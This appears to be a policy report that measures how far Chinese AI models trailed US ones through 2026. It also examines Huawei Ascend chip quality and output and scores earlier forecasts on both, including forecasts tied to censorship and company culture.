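CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives the scores behind the 2.7% gap. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Only the difference between Arena ratings matters, and 39 points means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the expected votes would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. The earlier figures are in percentage points and appear to be differences between test scores, so comparing 2.7% with them exaggerates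 how much the gap has closed.

According to the same source, R1 came within 0.4% of the leader in February 2025. By this measure, the gap was wider in March 2026 than a year earlier, contrary to what the headlines implied.

ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June 2026, compared with 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The estimate is apparently based on LiveBench, a collection of tests that regularly adds new questions. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3% and called it the lowest on record. Stanford's figure had been lower in March, so China Daily's figure can't come from Stanford's series.

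These percentages are useful for following one index over time. Bloomberg's fell quickly in early summer, which agrees with the shorter waits on the ECI. But converting a percentage into months requires knowing how fast the leader's score on the same index was rising.

### Estimates from late 2026

The lag of open-weight models is a reasonable estimate of China's lag, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, though Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026 the best open-weight model lagged by four months on average. It counted an open model as having caught up if there was at least a 5% chance, given the uncertainty in the scores, that it was better. When Epoch required a higher score instead, the lag was six months. The six-month figure is more consistent with the average gap of eight points on the Epoch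 Capabilities Index, which amounts to almost seven months of progress at the frontier.

Three more figures appeared that fall. In October, Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On November 27, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months, linking it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That figure is an upper limit on a possible future lag, so it shouldn't count as a measurement. A week later, Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* to calculate that Kimi-K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

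The table lists the measured lags by date, including those that follow from Epoch's published scores.

| Date | Chinese model | What the measure covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | General (ECI) | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | General (ECI) | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | General (ECI) | about 8 months | Epoch AI |
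| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model | General (ECI) | 4 or 6 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Five fields, some private tests | about 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking skills | 4 months | Clark |
| July 2026 | Kimi-K3 | General (ECI) | about 5 months | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi-K3 | Mostly agents and coding | 1.5 months | scaling01 |
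| October 2026 | Best open-weight model | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | Kimi-K3.1 Pro | Mostly agents and coding | about 3 months | Raschka |

On the ECI, the lag was about twice as long at the end of 2025 as when R1 came out, but it had shrunk by July 2026. The two figures from the Artificial Analysis index are weak evidence that it has grown since then, because scaling01 measured the lag on the day after a Chinese release, when it is smallest, and Raschka did the calculation separately.

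### Training for the test

Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar problems, but the model may improve much less at other tasks. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models, plausibly because their developers optimize more for public ones. If so, indexes that rely on public tests understate China's lag.

Developers may well train models for public tests, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the lag estimates for V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 by much. In CAISI's results, V4-Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software, and 16 points behind on CAISI's private programming test, as might be expected if it had been trained for the public one. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern. It scored 73% on the public test and 41% on the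 private one, while V4-Pro scored 74% and 44%. The private test may simply be harder and so separate strong models from middling ones. The ECI's lags for V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were also slightly longer than CAISI's, so it didn't overrate them by comparison.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Epoch can rate a model only if enough public results exist, so its index leaves out models such as Mythos Preview. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the announcement. The highest-rated American model on Epoch's index when Mythos Preview was announced was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 158.6. If scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview is right, a comparison of models on sale understated the American lead by more than two points, or about two months of progress.

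The effect on the backward-looking gap is smaller, because that gap depends on when American companies first reached the Chinese level, regardless of how good their best private model has become since. Counting Mythos Preview from February 24 barely changes Kimi-K3's lag, because OpenAI released a model just below Kimi-K3's level on February 5 and another above it on March 5.

American companies presumably had private models at that level before then, but Chinese companies also finish their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays affects the gap. scaling01 thinks American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the true gap. In July scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back much larger models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear. If the American delay keeps growing, published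 benchmarks will show China catching up even when it isn't.

### Verdicts on the size of the gap

Most of the specialists' estimates of the present can now be compared with a measurement from about the same date.

| Who and when | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | China was "at least two or three years behind" | Partly held |
| Xu, October 2024 | The gap would widen in 2026 | Failed, for released models |
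| Recorded Future, May 2025 | China was three to six months behind, and the gap was shrinking | Partly held |
| Toner, September 2025 | China was "something like six to 12 months" behind | Held |
| Graylin, spring 2026 | The gap had shrunk to two to three months | Partly held |
| Omaar, August 2024 | It was "only a matter of time" before China caught up | Too vague to score |

Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that China was a long way behind in 2023, but the lag was probably closer to one year than three. Toner's later estimate was much better. In September 2025 the best Chinese model was about five months behind on the ECI, within the estimate's allowance of a month or two. Chinese developers took nine months to match o3.

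Epoch's scores show that Heim's forecast failed by a wide margin. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best Chinese model on the ECI at the end of 2025, scored 146.5, slightly below o3, which came out two weeks before Heim's essay, and 8.6 points below GPT-5.2 Pro. The best evidence for Heim's forecast comes from Arena, where the two countries were much closer, but Stanford's figures still showed an American model ahead there in March 2026.

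Recorded Future's range was accurate. By Epoch's trend line, R1 was just under six months behind on the day the company published. But the gap had been growing. R1 was three points behind the leading American model in January and seven behind by May, because OpenAI had released o3. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking came within three points of the leader in July, but by December the gap had widened to almost nine.

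The gap narrowed again in 2026, which counts against Xu. On the ECI, the best Chinese model was about nine months behind at the start of the year and five months behind in July. Ahmed's figure of nine months would return the lag to where it began the year, but no published measure showed that by early December. Graylin was right that the gap was narrowing that spring but underestimated its size. On the ECI, the best Chinese model was five to six and a half months behind in April, and even the low end of DeepSeek's own estimate was three months.

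The sources differ on who leads, but they measure it differently. According to Fudan University's summary of Stanford's survey, Chinese and American models have repeatedly traded the lead since early 2025 in a comparison based on people's votes between answers. Epoch uses scored tests of many kinds, and every model that set a new record in its data between 2023 and August 2026 was American. Chinese models have come first at particular tasks, as Kimi-K3 did in building web pages, but none has led on a broad index of scored tests. Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was still behind in December 2026. Ding's forecast that the American lead would endure has therefore held for more than three years.

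## Huawei's Ascend chips and the forecasts about them

In their 2023 article, Toner, Xiao and Ding counted 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Huawei's Ascend line has since become the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Laboratories that could rely on Ascends would be much less vulnerable to American export controls, so forecasts about these chips are very influential in Washington.

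The claim that Huawei is catching up with Nvidia can mean that one Ascend chip performs almost as well as one Nvidia chip, or that Huawei makes almost as many chips. It can also mean that a laboratory can train a frontier model on Ascends, or only that it can run a finished model on them. How close Huawei is depends heavily on which meaning is used, and some forecasts that seem to contradict each other are about different questions.

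### What limits Chinese AI chips

A chip's computing power depends largely on how many transistors fit on it, and so on the manufacturing process. The finest processes need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's advanced chips, uses an older kind of light and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimeter. That is half the density of the process TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

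Some of the dies (single pieces of silicon) on every wafer don't work. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of dies that work, is about e^(−*dA*), where *d* is the number of defects per square millimeter and *A* is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, 12% of 800-square-millimeter dies would work.

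The formula gives a yield of 18% for the 666-square-millimeter die of Huawei's Ascend 910B, close to the 20% that sources gave Gregory Allen for his March 2025 CSIS report. Nvidia's yield was about 41.5% when it moved to a similar process at TSMC in 2020. Huawei's chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has dies of about 400 square millimeters, which would raise the yield to 35% at the same defect rate.

Memory has been the tightest limit, because AI chips sit idle when data arrives too slowly. The American plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaked in August 2024, four months before the controls came out, and Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Each Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, needs eight stacks. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was producing very little HBM at the start of 2026. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel,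 Kourabi and colleagues had already identified HBM as the bottleneck.

Large models also need fast links between chips. Nvidia joins 72 chips so that each can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others, even when all send at once. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384, and its newer SuperPoD connects up to 8,192. But chips far apart in a SuperPoD share connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published measurements that show how much this matters. Epoch AI nevertheless considers large systems the area where Huawei competes best.

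Finally, developers need software that turns their programs into instructions for the chip. Nvidia's version, CUDA, has been used and tested far more than Huawei's, CANN. In 2024, even Huawei's own employees found the Ascend software "difficult and unstable to use," according to a newspaper report that Allen cites. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives Huawei's count of 5,270 developers who use its AI chip software each month, a small number for a product meant to replace Nvidia's.

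### How good one Ascend is

The 910C combines two 910B dies in one package. DeepSeek reportedly found that it delivered about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running models but was unattractive for training them. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit arithmetic.

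The 950 comes in two versions with the same computing dies and different memory. The 950DT has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, about as much as an H100, but the 950PR has only 1.6, half as much as the older 910C. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reported that the chip's key feature was HBM of Huawei's own design. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably has no HBM, judging by its low bandwidth and a purported photograph, so Huawei seems to have designed the chip around the memory it could get.

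In the April 2025 essay that RAND republished, Lennart Heim wrote that Huawei's chips trailed the American state of the art by about four years. Epoch AI estimated a similar lag in 2026 and expects it to be three to four years through 2030. Even if the lag in years holds steady, the performance gap will grow if Nvidia improves quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be 17.5 times as fast on paper as Huawei's, up from about seven times.

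Huawei compares better when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips move the same amount of data per dollar. Moving data often matters more than arithmetic when a model is writing an answer.

### How many chips Huawei has made

Much of Huawei's early output relied on a failure of the export controls. TSMC made dies for a company that turned out to be buying them for Huawei. Government officials told Allen that there were more than 2 million of these dies. Heim put the number at about 3 million and estimated that they gave China as much computing power as 1 million H100s. By comparison, even the highest estimates of smuggled chips at the time were usually in the tens of thousands.

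Heim also estimated that the United States had 77% of total AI computing power and China 12%. By those figures the United States had about six and a half times as much as China, although he also wrote "roughly 10 times" in his essay. No later count uses the same method, so neither ratio can be checked directly, but production figures support his view that the American advantage was large.

The US government made a much more exact claim in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei had made about 800,000. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 of the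 910C alone in 2025, still well above Kessler's figure. Kessler may have left out chips with dies from TSMC, which would explain part of the difference.

Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had also struggled for much of 2025 to get finished chips to customers. By September 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but it did not say how many chips each system contained.

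Epoch AI estimates 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. Huawei's revenue forecast points to a similar number. Tom's Hardware reported that the company expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, or about $8,000 per chip if it ships 1.5 million. The 950PR sold for around 60,000 yuan in January, a little over $8,000.

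This table compares forecasts and plans with the evidence for the same period.

| Period | Forecast or plan | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | At most 200,000 Ascends (Commerce Department, June 2025) | About 800,000 (Epoch AI) |
| To early 2027 | "Millions of chips within the next year or two" (Allen, March 2025) | About 2.3 million in 2025 and 2026 together |
| 2026 | About 600,000 910Cs (Bloomberg's sources, 2025) | About 430,000 910Cs and 1.07 million 950s |
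| Early 2026 | 950PR in the first quarter (Huawei, September 2025) | Mass production in the first quarter |
| Late 2026 | 950DT in the fourth quarter (Huawei, September 2025) | Mass production likely in the second half of the year |
| 2027 | Ascend 960 in the fourth quarter (Huawei, September 2025) | Huawei now plans one version for the first quarter and one for the third |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 in the fourth quarter (Huawei, September 2025) | Not yet due |

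Huawei has kept to its September 2025 roadmap so far and has moved some dates forward. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the training version of the 960 is now due three quarters early. It also reports Huawei's admission that supply can't keep up with demand, so the launch dates don't show how many customers will get chips.

Prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% in 2026 and blamed tight component supply. The 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, according to TrendForce, and even the older 910C became more expensive. Slow manufacturing makes it harder for Huawei to catch up with demand. JPMorgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes about three for a similar process.

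Wafers do not seem to be the main problem. SMIC aimed for a capacity of 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Allen calculated that, even with a 20% yield, this could produce enough good dies for 400,000 910Cs a month if SMIC made nothing else. He didn't expect SMIC to do that, because Huawei also needs phone chips and SMIC has other customers. But even a third of that capacity would have been enough to make more chips than Huawei made in all of 2026.

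### Converting Ascends into H100s

Counting chips flatters Huawei because each Ascend does much less than an Nvidia chip. H100-equivalents correct for this. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's speed as a share of the H100's:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (speed of one chip / speed of one H100)

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 750,000 950PR chips and 320,000 950DT chips, which together equal about 540,000 H100s (1,070,000 × 0.505).

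The remaining 430,000 chips are 910Cs. They have no built-in support for 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares them with the H100 at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI puts the total for all Ascends at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which leaves 340,000 for the 910Cs, or about 0.79 each. By this measure, a 910C counts for more than a newer 950, though the 950 is faster at the 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic that developers increasingly use.

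Nvidia's 5.9 million chips have the computing power of about 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's by computing power, compared with 25% by number of chips. Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain, especially about smuggled memory, but even the top of its range puts Huawei at only 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

The same conversion supports Heim's estimate that the TSMC dies were worth 1 million H100s. Three million dies make at most 1.5 million 910Cs, worth about 1.2 million H100s. Allen's sources said that about a quarter of 910Cs failed during packaging, when the dies and memory go into a single unit. That loss would reduce the total to the equivalent of 900,000 H100s. Heim's estimate is between these two totals, but it depends on the number of dies, and Allen's sources gave a lower number.

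H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical computing power. In practice, an Ascend probably falls further behind Nvidia's chips because of its software. The measure also leaves out memory, where Huawei compares somewhat better. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in computing power and 3.2% in memory bandwidth.

### Training a frontier model on Chinese chips

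Training a model is a harder test of chips than running a finished one. Thousands of chips have to work on the same model for weeks and exchange results at every step, so one fault can hold up all of them. A company can run a finished model on many small groups of chips that work independently.

In 2025, DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Epoch AI writes that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This account is second-hand and may describe the same failure that ChinaTalk dated to mid-2025. It fits what Allen had heard a few months earlier from sources who said DeepSeek had tested Huawei's software, thought very little of it, and expected to wait years for a viable alternative to Nvidia.

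US officials identified the allegedly smuggled chips used to train V4 as Blackwells, Nvidia's generation after the H100. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, which Will DePue published in November 2026, provides technical evidence. Developers start training from random numbers, and traces of those numbers remain in the finished weights. DePue recovered the traces and looked for hardware and settings that could reproduce them.

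Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell. Earlier models from the same companies matched the H100's generation. For Kimi-K3 and V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, DePue confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips. The method identifies the hardware that created a model's starting weights, so it is strong but indirect evidence of which hardware trained the model. It also doesn't show whether the chips were smuggled or rented abroad. American rules still allowed such rentals when the companies built these models.

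The best evidence that Chinese chips can train large models is LongCat-2.0, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters that the food-delivery company Meituan released on June 30, 2026. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens with over 50,000 Chinese chips. V4-Pro has the same number of parameters and was trained on slightly less data. Trivium China, the consultancy where Schaefer is a partner, called LongCat-2.0 the largest model yet trained entirely on Chinese-made chips in *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026).

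Meituan did not name the chips. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, explains that outsiders inferred the Ascend 910C from clues such as the amount of memory per die. If they are right, the cluster had the computing power of about 40,000 H100s on paper. But calling the chips "Chinese-made" may then be too generous, because analysts who took a 910C apart found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Meituan may have shown that Chinese engineers can train a huge model without Nvidia, but not that China can do so without foreign chipmakers.

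LongCat-2.0 is a frontier-scale model, but its ability relative to the frontier is less clear. The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* reports Meituan's claim that it performs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google had released in February. LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 but behind Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If Meituan's comparison is fair, the model was about four months behind. But companies choose which test results they publish, and CAISI found a longer lag for DeepSeek's V4 than DeepSeek had admitted.

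Smaller projects make it less likely that LongCat was a fluke. In June, Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, listed five models trained on Chinese chips but described most of the work as experimental. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* reports that China Telecom used 8,192 Ascend 910Cs to train a 285-billion-parameter model, which it had redesigned to suit the chip.

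DeepSeek is preparing to try training on Huawei's Ascend chips again. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan for V5 to industry sources. The training will reportedly use the Ascend 950 and take place in 2027, according to Li (2026) in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*. Because DeepSeek abandoned Ascends once, a successful V5 would be better evidence that the chips can train such models than another model from a company with no such history.

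### Running models on Ascends

Huawei's chips have made faster progress at running models than at training them. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, noted that DeepSeek adapted V4 to run on Ascends, reportedly at Beijing's direction. Allen had written in March 2025 that DeepSeek was reportedly working on running its models on Ascends, but not on training them there. DeepSeek has since followed that sequence, running models on Ascends first.

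The 950PR, which has slower memory, is meant for reading the user's request, a step that takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little movement of data. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for writing the answer. The model writes the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each piece.

DeepSeek's main difficulty is still getting enough chips. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. This is one of the largest known orders for Ascends, and it would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. On paper, the chips would equal about 81,000 H100s, while Elon Musk's xAI already had a cluster of 200,000 H100-class chips in early 2025. The 950DT's fast memory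 narrows the gap a little for running models.

Frontier Chinese laboratories therefore often train models on Nvidia chips and run them on Chinese chips. This reserves the scarce Nvidia chips for training, where they are hardest to replace.

### Are the controls working or speeding up substitution?

Supporters of export controls can cite nearly every limit on Huawei's output as evidence that the controls work. The controls keep the best chip-printing machines from SMIC and foreign HBM from Huawei, which limits the quality and quantity of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made progress harder, slower and more expensive without stopping it. Chinese executives also complain about a shortage of computing power. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50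 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it. His admission is more credible because it appeared in a state newspaper article celebrating Chinese chips.

Others argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. When Chinese companies could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, they had little reason to struggle with Huawei's CANN software. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports that DeepSeek is now helping to shape the design of future Ascends. Each laboratory that switches to Ascends finds faults that Huawei can fix, which makes switching easier for the next one. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) quotes the Huawei executive Eric Xu as saying that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. That is weaker evidence of quality than it appears, because Washington and Beijing have both restricted Nvidia's sales there.

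Allen gives a reason to doubt that Huawei owes its rise to the export controls. In 2020, Huawei was about to make a 7 nm AI chip at TSMC, and Chinese agencies were under orders to replace foreign technology within three years. American sanctions then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Nvidia took the business. Without the controls, Huawei might have had fewer captive customers but access to far better factories.

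The two readings are compatible, because the controls increase demand for Ascends while reducing Huawei's ability to make them. Prices have risen in 2026, as one would expect from that combination. According to Epoch AI's figures, chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory provide more than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power for 2026. The stockpile should run out in 2026, so 2027 will be a better test of whether Chinese memory suppliers can replace foreign ones. CXMT has started making small amounts of a newer type of HBM and plans a large expansion in 2027.

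### Verdicts on the chip forecasts

The table groups the claims by question. It includes McGuire's forecast that Huawei would not catch Nvidia, published in a separate Council on Foreign Relations report in December 2025.

| Question | Who and when | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of one chip | Heim, April 2025 | Huawei's chips were about four years behind | Held |
| Quality of one chip | Allen, March 2025 | SMIC would probably be stuck at 7 nm, or a flawed 5 nm, for many years | Held so far |
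| Number of chips | Commerce Department, June 2025 | Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | Failed |
| Number of chips | Allen, March 2025 | Huawei would have millions of chips within a year or two | Held |
| Number of chips | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | HBM was the bottleneck | Held |
| Quality and number | McGuire, December 2025 | Huawei would not catch Nvidia | Held so far |
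| Training | Triolo and Schaefer, June 2024 | Clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips were "largely out of reach" for Chinese companies | Partly held |
| Training | DeepSeek, as Allen reported in March 2025 | Ascends and their software were years from being a viable alternative | Partly held |
| Running | Heim, April 2025 | A shortage of chips would limit how widely China could deploy its models | Held |

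The Commerce Department's estimate was the worst of these, even though the year it covered was nearly half over. If Epoch AI is right, it was too low by a factor of four, and an official who relied on it would have expected the controls to limit Huawei much more than they did. Allen's forecast of the number of chips was far better, but anyone who heard "millions of chips" without the conversion could have wrongly concluded that the industry was close to Nvidia's.

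Triolo and Schaefer are the only China specialists in the table with a forecast about training. They were right about the difficulty in 2024, and clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips remain rare in China, but Meituan's cluster of 50,000 chips made part of their forecast out of date within two years. Meituan's cluster also came sooner than DeepSeek's reported assessment would suggest, although DeepSeek still had no Ascend-trained frontier model by December 2026.

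McGuire's forecast has been easy to satisfy so far because Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. It will stay easy to satisfy for several years unless Epoch AI has badly underestimated how much memory China will produce. Even in Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, fewer than Nvidia is making in 2026.

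## Whether the reasons given for the forecasts held up

Specialists gave several reasons besides a shortage of chips for doubting Chinese AI. In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding also cited censorship and a habit of reworking foreign research. Ding added commercial pressure, a lack of open source and slow diffusion.

Most of these reasons could be used to forecast that Chinese models would stay far behind American ones, or just that they wouldn't take the lead. Chinese models have since come within months of the frontier without leading it, so a reason may help explain why China hasn't led even if it was a poor reason to expect a gap of years.

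### Censorship

Toner, Xiao and Ding expected Chinese developers to struggle to build chatbots that obeyed the country's rules and still answered most questions properly. A chatbot can write about anything, and the rules hold companies responsible for what their chatbots write. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models weren't even allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine would recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Toner, Xiao and Ding thought developers understood their models too poorly to block forbidden topics without making the models' other answers worse.

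After Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023, Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford, predicted that censorship made Chinese models unlikely to "approach the level of ChatGPT," according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. The economist Stephen Roach made a similar argument in the South China Morning Post's *How censorship in China could hold back its quest for AI supremacy*. Early evidence seemed to support them. When ChinaTalk tested Ernie, the chatbot's filter rejected even a question about why Hawaii is part of the United States.

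By early 2024 the results were much better. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put four open-ended questions about politics and law to four Chinese models and compared their answers with GPT-4's. GPT-4 did best, but the Chinese models were close behind when a question didn't trigger censorship. All four criticized Beijing's policy on chips and made the same main points as GPT-4. Their failures were on more sensitive subjects. On a Chinese platform, Alibaba's model gave a garbled answer about the rule of law that mentioned "the rule of Frosty," and several versions of the models refused to write an imaginary speech by Donald Trump about China.

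The test had only four questions, and none involved math or programming. But censorship should damage answers about politics the most, so a good result on political questions is informative.

Yu's account of how the censorship works also suggests why it did so little harm on other subjects. Companies train a model to favor official positions, then add a separate filter that cuts off the conversation when it finds forbidden words. The filter can block a good answer, but it can't make the model worse at algebra. ChinaFile reported similar behavior in the R1 app, which sometimes displayed the model's reasoning about a sensitive question, then deleted it and refused to answer. Much of the progress since 2024 has also come from training on math and programming problems, which rarely involve politics.

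Censorship did make R1's political answers worse. Researchers at the University of Southern California asked R1 more than 600 sensitive questions, ChinaFile reports. R1 left fewer than 2% unanswered, but more than 11% of its answers didn't match its own reasoning or the question. Yaqiu Wang, a fellow at the University of Chicago, argues that censorship also distorts the training data and can therefore spoil answers on nonpolitical subjects. That is plausible, but Wang doesn't measure the effect, and any effect was too small to stop R1 from nearly matching o1 in math.

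Xu Chenggang's forecast was wrong, and so was the expectation in the 2023 article that Chinese chatbots would struggle with ordinary questions. Censorship may have delayed companies in 2023, because they needed official approval before releasing a chatbot to the public, but it didn't keep their models years behind.

Ding's own predictions about the rules had mixed results. He told Asterisk that Beijing would probably soften its draft requirements for training data, and it did relax some of them. He also thought companies might avoid the burden of censorship by making business software instead of public chatbots. Some did, but DeepSeek released a public chatbot anyway, and it became very popular.

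### Company culture

Ding told Asterisk in 2023 that OpenAI and DeepMind had unusual freedom to experiment, while the best Chinese laboratories, such as Alibaba's and Tencent's, had to meet targets for making money. He thought this was why Chinese companies invested in models like GPT-3 only after OpenAI had shown that they worked.

Liang Wenfeng agreed with much of this in the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated from a sub-brand of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. He said Chinese companies had spent 30 years putting money before innovation, and that when ChatGPT came out, investors and large companies thought the gap was too big and chose to focus on applications. He thought they had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organize talented people.

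Liang said that DeepSeek's researchers chose their own projects and could use the company's chips without asking permission. One result was multi-head latent attention, a new design for the part of a model that keeps track of earlier text. Language models normally store a lot of data about every earlier token. DeepSeek's design compresses this data, which cuts memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. A young researcher had the idea while summarizing how the standard design had evolved, and a team then spent months getting it to work.

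DeepSeek's success supports Ding's reason but contradicts his conclusion. As he would have expected, a laboratory without revenue targets did original research, but he hadn't allowed for a hedge fund that would pay for one. Liang's account of working life at the company he founded is weaker evidence than its published designs, because he was talking to an admiring interviewer and a reputation for freedom and curiosity helps with hiring. DeepSeek's financial independence proved temporary. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but by April 2026 the company was looking for investors.

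Revenue targets were a poor reason to expect a long lag, because laboratories under more commercial pressure caught up too. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) describes doubts that start-ups with less money could repeat DeepSeek's success. Moonshot did so with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax followed. Alibaba, one of Ding's examples, also made the first Chinese models to match GPT-4 and o1 outright on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

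Research habits may better explain why Chinese companies so rarely go first. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on January 10, 2026, that Chinese researchers preferred safe problems. Once someone had shown that a method worked, they were confident of mastering it within months, but few wanted to explore long-term memory, where nobody knew whether success was possible. He also thought they paid too much attention to leaderboards. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of the discussion.

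Justin Lin of Alibaba said at the same event that meeting delivery commitments took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could put a great deal into research. His complaint is partly about chips, since a company with more of them could do both. It is hard to tell how much of the caution comes from culture rather than a shortage of chips, so Ding's reason partly held.

### Imitation and distillation

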